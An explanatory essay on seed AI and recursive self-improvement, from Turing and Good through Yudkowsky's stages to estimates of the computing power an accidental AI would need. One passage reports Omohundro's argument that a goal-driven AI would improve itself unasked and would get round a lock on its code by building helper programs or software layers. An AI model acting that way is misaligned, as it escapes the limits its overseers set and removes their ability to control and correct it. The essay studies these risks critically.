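# How Soon a Seed AI Could Arise, by Accident or by Design, and What It Would Require

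## What a seed AI is, and what "by accident" can mean

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that understands and changes its own design, so that its improvements make it better at finding further improvements. People would build the first version, which would probably be much less capable than they are, and past some point the system would keep improving itself without them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small American non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, coined the term.

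Seed AI attracts interest because it might start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI carries out the next round. If each round achieved more than the last, AI ability might rise very fast, leaving people little time to correct a mistake in the early versions. Writers call such a rise an intelligence explosion. Some people doubt that the process would get far before it ran short of ideas, data or computing power.

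How soon anyone could build a seed AI, and whether it could happen by accident, depend partly on what counts as one. The usual idea of a seed AI has changed a good deal since 2002.

### Precursors

The idea of a machine that improves itself is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) argued that a machine could help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its own behaviour. He thought of these as possibilities of the near future. He also estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years, working without a mistake, and proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it instead. In that scheme the experimenter still makes the improvements, by testing how well one child machine learns and then altering the next.

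The statistician I. J. Good gave that job to the machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the institute that grew out of Yudkowsky's non-profit, quotes the passage as the origin of the idea. Good's argument begins with a machine already above the human level, whereas a seed AI begins below it.

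### Weak and strong self-improvement

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002; printed 2007) defined a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The paper is most useful here for its contrast between two kinds of process that build on their own results.

Anything that steadily improves has two parts, an improver and the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly the same. Human culture is Yudkowsky's example. Each discovery makes the next one easier, so knowledge accumulates at a growing rate, but the brains making the discoveries have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. Biological evolution is another example, with natural selection as the constant improver and genes as the material. Likewise, a chemist who learns a new technique does better chemistry with the same brain.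 In strong self-improvement, the gains make the improver itself better. For example, a program that rewrites its own search procedure searches better from then on, including when it searches for its next rewrite.

Yudkowsky warned against concluding that a small self-improving program must take off. A seed AI would start with very little intelligence to apply to itself, whereas human culture developed through brains that were already powerful. The comparison with human culture therefore gives no assurance of even exponential growth early on, though it sets no limit on later growth either. Recursive self-improvement would come only after people had built a working general intelligence, and he thought it useless as a shortcut to that point.

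Eric Baum, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he saw no real difference between strongly and weakly self-improving processes. He suggested that an intelligent system may have a top layer that knows almost nothing, like an auctioneer who only compares bids, and that improving the layers below could make the whole system as clever as one liked while the top layer stayed fixed. He thought culture may have done something similar to people, because the axiomatic method and the skill of imagining what others think are partly inventions, and they changed thought itself. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, answered that an agent can turn its entire intelligence on itself, whichever layer that intelligence mostly comes from, and that culture doesn't change the brain's underlying machinery. People can't, for example, make their neurons run at 200 MHz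 instead of 200 Hz by thinking. The 2002 paper had said that a seed AI is strongly self-improving, but he now thought only that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

Baum is right that people have become somewhat better at making improvements. They can change their habits, methods and tools. But a program with access to its own code, and perhaps to the design of its hardware, could still change much more of what it uses to improve itself.

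### Stages on the way

An AI can contribute nothing to its own design, need no help with it, or fall anywhere in between. The 2002 paper divides this range into stages along several scales. One scale, which tracks how programmers and the AI split the work of improvement, has four stages. Yudkowsky then named two more as the obvious successors, which he had held back because the field treated the subject as taboo. The example below follows a hypothetical team through all six stages as it develops an AI that answers questions by searching a large memory.

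| Stage | How the work divides | A task on the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compiler level | The AI can do no more than an optimising compiler, the standard tool that turns a programmer's code into efficient machine instructions. It cannot improve a design. | The AI notices that the search loop repeats one calculation a million times with the same result, and moves it outside the loop. |
| 2. A handful of parts | The AI understands and improves a few components. Its total contribution is small beside the programmers'. | The AI swaps the routine that sorts search results for a faster one, and checks it with a speed test that the programmers wrote. |
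| 3. "Strongly" programmer-dominated | The AI may do a significant share of the work, but almost all progress comes from the programmers' creativity. | The programmers decide to store memories as a web of linked facts. The AI writes most of the code, converts the old data and fixes the bugs. |
| 4. "Weakly" programmer-dominated | Both sides make the same kind of improvement. The programmers are better at it, or have more time for it. | Both sides propose rules for which memories to keep. A few of the AI's proposals win the trials, and most of the winners come from people. |
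| 5. Rough equality | AI-driven and human-driven development are about equal. | The AI redesigns the memory, the people redesign the reasoning component, and each redesign raises the system's scores by a similar amount. |
| 6. AI in the lead | AI-driven development exceeds human-driven development. | The AI works out that memory and reasoning should be a single component, then designs and builds it. Suggestions from people add little. |

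An AI could write nearly all of a project's code and still be at stage 3 if people supplied the ideas, so the figures laboratories publish about their own code do not by themselves show that an AI has passed that stage. The paper adds that at stage 2 the AI's work on itself is useful only as a measure of progress and does not noticeably speed up the project.

A scale separate from the six stages describes whether the process could continue on its own. The lowest level is programs with a fixed set of routines, which stop when the routines find nothing more to do. Next are programs that search for improvements, but for these, exponential increases in computing power produce only small, steady gains. Higher up, an AI can always find many small improvements, but only its programmers can make it smart enough to find new kinds. Above that, the AI's own improvements sometimes make it smart enough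 to find them. Beyond that is open-ended self-improvement, where by the time the AI has used up every improvement it can see, it has become capable enough to see new ones, and progress continues without human programmers.

Yudkowsky compared this to a ladder on which reaching one rung may or may not bring the next within reach. An AI at stage 6 might do most of the work for a year and then stall. An AI inferior to people in most respects might keep improving if it were unusually good at programming. Humans read code by slow, abstract reasoning, so a machine with something like a built-in sense for code could overtake them in programming before it did in other areas. Yudkowsky admitted that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins.

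### From one program to a laboratory

Later descriptions of seed AI narrowed the idea and in one respect reversed it. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a wiki article on an online forum where people discuss AI risk, defines it as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, probably starting from minimal intelligence. MIRI describes it as a way for a system to learn to be intelligent on its own, without first reaching the human level. Both come close to the shortcut that the 2002 paper ruled out. The idea of one program editing its own source code also fits badly with how people build AI today.

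Most leading AI systems are neural networks. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short and does simple arithmetic. It multiplies the input by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes them through many layers. The stored numbers are called model weights, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Nearly everything the system can do depends on their values, which come from training rather than from a programmer. During training, a computer gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, compares the network's guess with the right answer, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. The guesses become good after a vast number of these steps. The finished weights and the code that runs them make up a model.

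Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, performs 10^21 FLOP.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act in steps. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. For example, a chatbot asked about a bug suggests a fix, while an agent opens the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

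A system like this gains little by rewriting its own source code, because its abilities are in the weights, which neither the model nor its makers can read as they would read a program. Developers usually get a better model by training again with better data, a better method or more compute. This takes data centres, many experiments and, so far, many people. So if anything improves itself, it is the whole laboratory, where people, models and tools together produce the next model, which is then used in the same work.

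*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes recursive self-improvement as a loop. AI systems speed up AI research, which makes it possible to run faster, more numerous and perhaps more capable AI systems, and these speed up research again. The loop can begin before AI research is fully automated. According to the report, one form of it is plausibly under way already, with AI selecting or writing better training data for its successors.

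The same report breaks recent progress into three rates. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3, so a given level of performance takes roughly a third of the compute it took the year before. AI that does research affects efficiency most directly, because training methods are software. Its effect on chips and money is less direct, because those depend on factories and investors.

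While people supply most of the ideas, a laboratory of this kind sits somewhere in the middle of the 2002 stages. If the models took over the entire job, they would meet the test of strong self-improvement, since each model would be a better improver than the one before. It seems to matter little that model A would be designing model B rather than changing its own weights, because the consequences that make people care about seed AI would be much the same. A stricter reader could still insist that a seed AI must modify itself. Other writers have broadened the idea similarly. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, for example, counts hardware, learning and the master algorithm as separate levels on which an AI may improve.

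### Deliberate design, unintended creation and unnoticed crossing

"By accident" can mean that the builders of a seed AI did not want one, or that they wanted one but did not notice that they had it.

The most straightforward case is deliberate design, where a project sets out to build a seed AI and knows when it has built one. Yudkowsky's 2002 plan was to pursue general intelligence as a means to seed AI, and seed AI as a means to greater-than-human intelligence. How soon such a project could succeed depends on how hard the problem is and how much computing power and knowledge it takes.

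Unintended creation means that a seed AI arises from work that did not aim at one. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software for its customers. The agent must read large programs, find out why they fail, and design tests for changes. Much of AI research consists of the same activities. If somebody then assigns the agent routine work on the company's own training code, the company may have most of a self-improving system that nobody planned. This case depends on whether training an agent in other skills also gives it the skills of an AI researcher, and on whether the system has the access and computing power to use them on its successors. The 2002 paper also allows for a stranger version, with no general intelligence at the start. Evolution had none, and it produced human minds. Yudkowsky still advised aiming for general intelligence first. He found the alternative disturbing because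 he saw no way to give such a blind process anything like human morals.

In an unnoticed crossing, a project is trying to build self-improving AI, and its researchers don't notice when the system passes the point of open-ended self-improvement. Nobody knows where that point is, and it is hard to detect from inside the project. While researchers keep contributing ideas, a system that still needs them may look just like one that no longer does. To tell the difference, a laboratory would have to take its people off the project and see whether progress continued. Turing foresaw part of this problem when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, even if he can predict some of its behaviour, a description that fits trained neural networks very well.

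A real project may be partly deliberate and partly accidental. *What I Think, If Not Why*, an essay on self-improving AI, describes a default case in which researchers with only shallow insight build a system that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. The system makes changes that help on balance but may alter its values, and it becomes able to improve itself reliably only later. Its builders would not understand what they had made, whether they had wanted a self-improving system or only a cleverer program. If a laboratory openly sets out to automate its own research, any seed AI it creates is intended, but the laboratory could still fail to notice when its researchers stopped being necessary.

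## Arguments about whether a seed AI could appear unintended

The main arguments about whether a seed AI could appear unintended are older than today's AI systems. Some concern how a machine could become intelligent without anyone designing it to be, and others why an AI with an ordinary purpose might start improving itself.

### The falling line

In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and that number was doubling every couple of years. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how this growth affected the difficulty of building an AI. People usually imagined a rising curve of computing power that would one day cross the level of the human brain, at which point AI would arrive. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew how much computing power an AI needed, and that the answer probably depended on the researchers. A brilliant team might manage with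 a slow computer where a mediocre team would need a fast one. His own picture goes as follows:

1. The computing power available to a research project keeps growing.
2. More computing power makes the problem easier, so researchers need less intelligence to solve it. On a graph, the intelligence they need is a line that starts far above the human level and slowly descends.
3. Below the line are the AI projects of the day, like a row of peaks. When the line comes down to the highest peak, that project creates AI.
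4. The line keeps falling. With vast computing power, the job no longer takes an AI researcher, and any good hacker may be able to do it.
5. With what he called "supersaturated" computing power, the intelligence required may drop so low that people could create AI by accident. He gave two examples of such power: one parallel computer with a thousand times the power of a human brain, or a global network with a million times that power.

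Yudkowsky did not derive either figure. The network presumably needs more because its parts communicate slowly. Whether existing computers have passed these thresholds depends on how many operations per second are equivalent to a brain, and estimates of that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky did suggest how computing power might replace understanding. In directed evolution, a computer makes many variants of a program, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. He thought that with enough computing power this method would become at least as powerful as intelligent design. The argument needs some such process, because speed alone doesn't produce a mind. A weather model that runs a million times faster only gives a finer forecast. The skill required could therefore stop falling well above zero, at the level it takes to set up a suitable search.

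The passage is about AI in general, and an accidental AI need not be a seed AI. It might have no talent for programming, or no access to its own code. But Yudkowsky also thought that a seed AI on a faster machine might need less intelligence to be capable of a "hard takeoff", meaning very rapid self-improvement.

The argument also implies that someone should already have built an AI on purpose by the time an accident is possible, because as the task slowly gets easier, the best deliberate project will be able to do it before anyone who isn't trying. Yudkowsky expected, and hoped, that the projects closest to a hard takeoff would be the ones aiming for it. He also described how the order could change. If most countries gave up AI research while computers kept improving, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker in a basement, and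 could finally arise by pure accident. The order could also change if the strongest project were aiming at a commercial product that happened to need most of the same abilities.

Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of another person with the same name. He was unsure about his writing from 2002 and 2003, the period of the paper that defined seed AI. He disavowed his early work as a whole, without identifying a mistake in the argument about computing power. The argument may still be right, but the fact that Yudkowsky once made it is not a reason to rely on it.

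### Networks that "wake up"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, suggested in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence without anyone building an AI. He thought the Internet might reach that point before any other technology did. He saw an early sign in Usenet, a network of discussion groups where system administrators helped one another. He believed the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without this "group mind".

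Usenet is good evidence that people and computers can together solve problems that neither could solve alone, but it is weak evidence that a seed AI could appear unintended. People did the thinking, and the network would have stopped improving if they had all logged off. Vinge also didn't explain what would turn many connected machines into one system that could redesign itself. More connections let messages travel further and faster, but something in the network still has to learn from them.

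Vinge's other suggestion is more plausible. He thought the event that set off a runaway rise in intelligence would probably surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He expected this because he thought writing the software would take many false starts, so intelligent machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The first version that worked would then have plenty of computing power to spare, and a small change could have a very large effect. His researchers do want to build an intelligent machine, so this is closer to succeeding without noticing than to creating one unintentionally.

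Vinge also took seriously the possibility that computers would become very powerful but never "wake up". If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, the hardware of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Chips would then stop improving before they reached that level, because people couldn't automate their increasingly complex design.

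### A reason to self-improve

A capable AI might work on improving itself even if its makers built it for something else. In *The basic AI drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including self-improvement, unless their makers explicitly counteract them.

He called these tendencies drives, but the argument applies to any system that has a goal, predicts the results of its possible actions, and takes the action most likely to achieve the goal, even if it has nothing like hunger or ambition. One possible action is to change its own software or hardware. Most actions help once, but a change that makes the system learn faster helps with everything it does afterward, so the system will tend to rate such changes highly.

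In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Even if nobody told the robot to improve its own code, it would have a reason to, because better code wins more games. Omohundro doubted that its makers could prevent this by locking the code, because a sufficiently intelligent system would treat the lock as another problem to solve. It might build a second program to do calculations its own code couldn't, or add a layer of software on top of the locked code and improve that layer instead.

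An agent has more reason to improve itself when it has more work ahead. Suppose an agent that checks invoices could spend ten hours rewriting its checking routine to save one minute per invoice. The rewrite would save time overall only after 600 invoices, so it would help an agent with a permanent job but not one with fifty invoices to finish by the evening. Omohundro had in mind systems whose goals cover results over their entire future, while many of today's agents receive a task that ends within hours.

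Self-modification is also risky for the system itself. Omohundro pointed out that a modification that subtly changed the system's goals would be very bad by the standards of its present goals, so the system would have reason to study itself closely first. This would be hard for a neural network, whose weights are hard to interpret. A network that couldn't tell whether its successor would share its goals might serve those goals better by not modifying itself.

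Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in this theory in four ways, one of which was to consider the messy case of human motivation. People have goals and can foresee results, so the argument should apply to them too. Omohundro thought it did, and cited the $8 billion human self-improvement industry. But that is a very small part of what people spend, and most people would like to be cleverer or more disciplined but do little about it. An AI that learned its habits from human writing might likewise make little effort to improve itself.

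Even a strong drive to improve itself would not give a system the ability to do so. The chess robot can rewrite its program only if it already understands chess programs well enough to write a better one. Omohundro's argument is therefore a reason to worry more about a capable AI that has access to its own code or training, but it doesn't explain how anyone could build such an AI by accident.

### What evolution can and cannot prove

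The best-known reason to think that general intelligence can arise without a designer is that natural selection produced human beings without a plan. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution is evidence about how hard the problem is. If a blind process produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers shouldn't find it extremely hard to build. In the second, engineers repeat the process by running evolutionary programs on very fast computers. This version is more relevant to accidents, because the engineers wouldn't have to understand what they produced. But a straightforward repeat would take more computing power than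 another century of progress in chips would supply.

Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explained why our own existence doesn't prove this. Suppose that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces intelligent beings. Those beings would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, just as they would if success were routine, because nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failures. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for anyone to observe something determine what they will see.

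Philosophers disagree about how much this effect matters, depending on which of two rules they accept for reasoning about their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some relevant kind. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also treat their existence as evidence for theories on which there are many observers.

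Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people will exist, each in a numbered room. Heads gives ten people and tails gives a thousand. You find you are in room 7. Under SSA, heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails, because one person in ten would be in room 7 after heads and only one in a thousand after tails. Under SIA, you also weight tails a hundred times more, because it creates a hundred times as many people you might have been. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

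The two rules give very different results for evolution. Under SSA, if the relevant observers are intelligent beings, all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so they can't infer from this how hard it was. SIA favors universes with more observers, and a universe where intelligence evolves easily has vastly more of them, which outweighs almost any evidence that it is hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom noted that SIA has other implications many people find hard to accept. For example, someone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it. A reader who rejects this kind of reasoning has to look at the biological record instead.

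Several animals evolved intelligence separately from humans, which is evidence that a fair amount of intelligence is not very hard to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. These cases count as evidence because selection effects guarantee only that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, not that it will also evolve on other branches.

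They leave several gaps. In a set of slides, Shulman gave three ways to read them: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one, or the common ancestor may already have had, by extraordinary luck, a kind of brain that was easy to extend. The third reading is hard to exclude because nervous systems of this kind seem to have evolved only once.

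The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose intelligence required n very unlikely steps in sequence. The chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. So among the few planets that produce intelligence while they are habitable, the share that have done so after a fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about another billion, which makes f roughly 0.8. With seven steps, the share is 0.8^7, or about 0.21, so about one in five of these planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. The economist Robin Hanson also reached 21 per cent. With thirty steps, the share would be about one in 800.

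A long series of lucky accidents therefore looks unlikely, and the model allows at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. A few hard steps overall remain quite possible. The physicist Brandon Carter even argued that intelligence is probably rare, because it usually takes much longer to evolve than the time a planet has. If it usually evolved quickly, it would be odd for us to appear so late, and there is no reason for its usual timescale to match the life of a star.

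These points make the evolution argument weaker than it first seems, but it is still useful. Evolution produced general intelligence without foresight, so such a process can do it. The animal evidence and the timing make it less likely that everything after the first nervous systems depended on extreme luck. None of this shows how often such a process would succeed on a computer, or what resources it would need.

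Using evolution as a model of accidental AI has a further problem. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could save many orders of magnitude of computing power by avoiding nature's waste, for example by selecting directly for intelligence or setting a series of gradually harder tests. But these savings come from aiming at intelligence. People with a different goal, such as a program that can solve customers' problems, would get them only if that goal led them to select for much the same thing.

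Evolution produced human intelligence, but humans are not seed AIs because they can't redesign their own brains. An artificial copy of that intelligence would still need access to its own workings and enough skill to improve them.

### Machinery that nobody wrote

The usual argument against an accidental seed AI is that complicated things that work don't arise without a cause. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2001 book that a complex ability made of many cooperating parts "will not spontaneously materialize in the source code". He used this rule mainly against the idea that AIs would automatically become selfish or resentful like people, but it applies equally to the ability to self-improve.

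Yudkowsky explained in his 2002 paper why chance alone is so unlikely to build complex machinery. If an eye needed five parts, each produced by a separate gene present in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Evolution gets around this by spreading one part at a time, so each part has to be useful before the next appears. General intelligence appeared only after evolution had built much other machinery for other reasons. A human designer can plan several parts together and install them all at once, which is why Yudkowsky thought that AI would come from design. For the same reason, he rejected the shortcut of letting a simple program improve itself into a mind, and called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

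The rule about source code is compatible with the falling line. Complex machinery needs a cause, but that cause can be a long enough search instead of a designer. A seed AI could arise by accident only if somebody ran a powerful search for some other purpose.

AI developers now run such searches routinely, because training a neural network is a search for weights that produce fewer errors. A network trained to predict the next move in written records of chess games will make fewer errors if it tracks where the pieces are, so training can produce that tracking even though nobody programmed or requested it. Yudkowsky's rule remains literally true because the source code stays just as short, but the complexity is now in the weights.

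Yudkowsky came close to allowing for this in the 2002 paper. He wrote that neural networks and evolutionary programs are not generally intelligent, but that people can train them on any problem whose solution is easy enough to reach with the available computing power. He regarded them as tools for the early stages of an AI project. He did not expect people to rely so heavily on a single trained network, and he criticised AI researchers for looking for one simple process behind all of intelligence.

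Training therefore makes the argument from design much weaker, because people no longer need to understand an ability to produce it. But training must still reach the ability through small changes, each of which has to reduce the error immediately. As with evolution, this makes it hard to reach an ability that is useless until it is complete.

Skill at AI research doesn't seem to be like that. Its parts, such as programming and planning experiments, are each useful on their own, and developers have commercial reasons to train for all of them. A model could therefore acquire most of them one by one while its developers thought of it as a better programmer. Experiments can test whether trained models do gain abilities that nobody aimed for.

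The design argument is stronger for the rest of the process. Somebody has to choose the network, collect the data, decide what counts as an error and pay for the computers. Large training runs are expensive and take planning, so nobody starts one by accident. A model with the right skills would still need access to training code and a great deal of computing power, which people would normally have to provide. If they did so for convenience, without thinking of the model as a possible seed AI, the result would still count as unintended, even though people had chosen each step.

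## Estimates of the computing power required

Nobody knows how much computing power a seed AI would need, because nobody has built one. Most published estimates are for an AI that can do whatever a human brain can do, which is slightly different. A seed AI might need less computing power than that if it were good at programming and poor at most other things, or more if each improvement took thousands of experiments to find. Some estimates give the speed a computer would need to run such an AI, in FLOP/s, and others give the total computation needed to create it, in FLOP.

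### How fast a brain works

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec began with the retina, because scientists understood it better than the rest of the nervous system. He reasoned in three steps:

1. The retina picks out edges and movement in an image. Moravec worked on robot vision and knew roughly how many operations a program needed for the same job. He put the retina at about a billion operations per second.
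2. The brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. He settled on a factor between the two, 10,000.
3. Multiplying gives 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain.

He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010, which happened, and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 already exceed it.

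Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimates the brain's computing power by counting the signals between neurons. It assumes 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second and each signal holds 5 bits, the brain performs about 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom uses this as his high estimate and a figure like Moravec's, 10^14, as his low one.

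Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts what neurons do. A brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on average each carries somewhere between one signal every ten seconds and one every second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
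- The functional method is Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already do, such as the part that handles vision, and scales up. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because nobody is sure what else that part does.
- The limit method comes from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that.
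- The communication method measures how fast the brain moves information around. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* used TEPS, a measure of how many links in a large network a computer can follow per second, and put the brain between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10^14. The best supercomputer of the time managed 2.3 × 10^13, so the brain was somewhere between about equal and thirty times faster.

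Carlsmith, a philosopher, concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match what the human brain does, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Both figures assume the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

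A computer needs enough memory as well as speed. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, so by Carlsmith's middle estimate a single chip is as fast as a brain. But the chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 1,250 chips. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he couldn't store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

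### The thresholds of 2001

Yudkowsky's two thresholds for an accidental AI were a thousand brains' worth of computing power in one machine and a million brains' worth across a network. He gave no figure for the brain itself. One simple count runs as follows:

1. A hundred trillion synapses (10^14), each carrying 200 signals per second, perform 2 × 10^16 operations per second.
2. A thousand brains therefore perform 2 × 10^19, which is the speed of 20,000 H100 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s each.
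3. A million brains perform 2 × 10^22, which is the speed of 20 million chips.

Single computers passed the lower threshold some time ago. *Our gigafactory of compute*, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, describes a cluster in Memphis called Colossus that connects 200,000 H100s. Together they provide 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to 10,000 brains.

The world seems to have passed the higher threshold too. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives a world total of 20.2 million for 31 March 2026. No count is available for late 2026, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, total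 sales would have passed 40 million by then.

These counts of "H100-equivalents" compare chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second, twice its rate at 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. If 8-bit operations are precise enough to simulate a synapse, 10 million chips match the computing power of a million brains, and the world passed the threshold during 2025.

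The figure for the brain matters far more. Neurons can fire 200 times a second, but most fire much more slowly most of the time, so counting every synapse at that rate gives a high estimate. The table shows the same calculation for Carlsmith's range, at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

| Operations per second for one brain | Chips for a thousand brains | Chips for a million brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of the mechanistic range) | 10 | 10,000 |
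| 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2 × 10^16 (every synapse at 200 signals a second) | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10^17 (high end of the mechanistic range) | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 10^21 (less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more) | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

Colossus exceeds the single-computer threshold in every row except the last. The world's chips exceed the network threshold in the first three rows but not the fourth, though they may be close with 8-bit arithmetic.

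It is therefore hard to rule out an accidental AI by arguing that computers are too slow, unless the brain is far more powerful than Carlsmith thought likely. But passing a threshold of computing power doesn't make an accident probable. An accident would still require a search for intelligent programs, and the world's chips are not running one big search. Many of them run software that selects advertisements and videos for social media users. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

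### How much work it takes to create a mind

A computer fast enough to run an AI may be much too slow to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that recognises images. Classifying one picture takes about 10^10 FLOP, but training the network took 10^19, a billion times as much.

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), used several quantities from biology as reference points.

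The smallest estimate is the computation that one person's brain performs while growing up and learning a profession. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds (32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain's speed gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

The largest estimate is the total computation performed by every nervous system in the evolutionary line that led to humans. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any one time, most of them no smarter than a tiny worm, whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, this comes to roughly 10^41 FLOP.

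These two figures differ by a factor of 10^17, and each has an obvious fault. The lifetime figure leaves out what evolution had already done to prepare a newborn's brain to learn language, recognise faces and so on. The evolution figure includes computation that did not contribute to human intelligence, such as the everyday activity of worms' nervous systems.

Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between the two. These assume a neural network that needs about as much computing power as a brain, and extrapolate from smaller networks to predict how many training examples it would need. The total computing power required for training depends heavily on how long each example lasts. Suppose the network runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and needs 10^13 examples. If it can tell after one second whether it did well, training takes 10^29 FLOP. If it has to work for a day before it finds out, training takes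 nearly 10^34. Research is closer to the second case, since an experiment may run for days before anyone knows whether the idea behind it was good. Short tasks might still teach most of the skills research needs, but nobody could work out in advance how much they would teach.

### Does biology tell us anything?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected this entire approach. He pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would infer that AI became possible when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison is worthless because computers use energy very differently from brains. He thought comparing their computation was also worthless, because they use computation very differently too.

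In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power human-level AI would take at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to graph, the second is hard to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. Even a careful study of the retina doesn't help with either of the last two.

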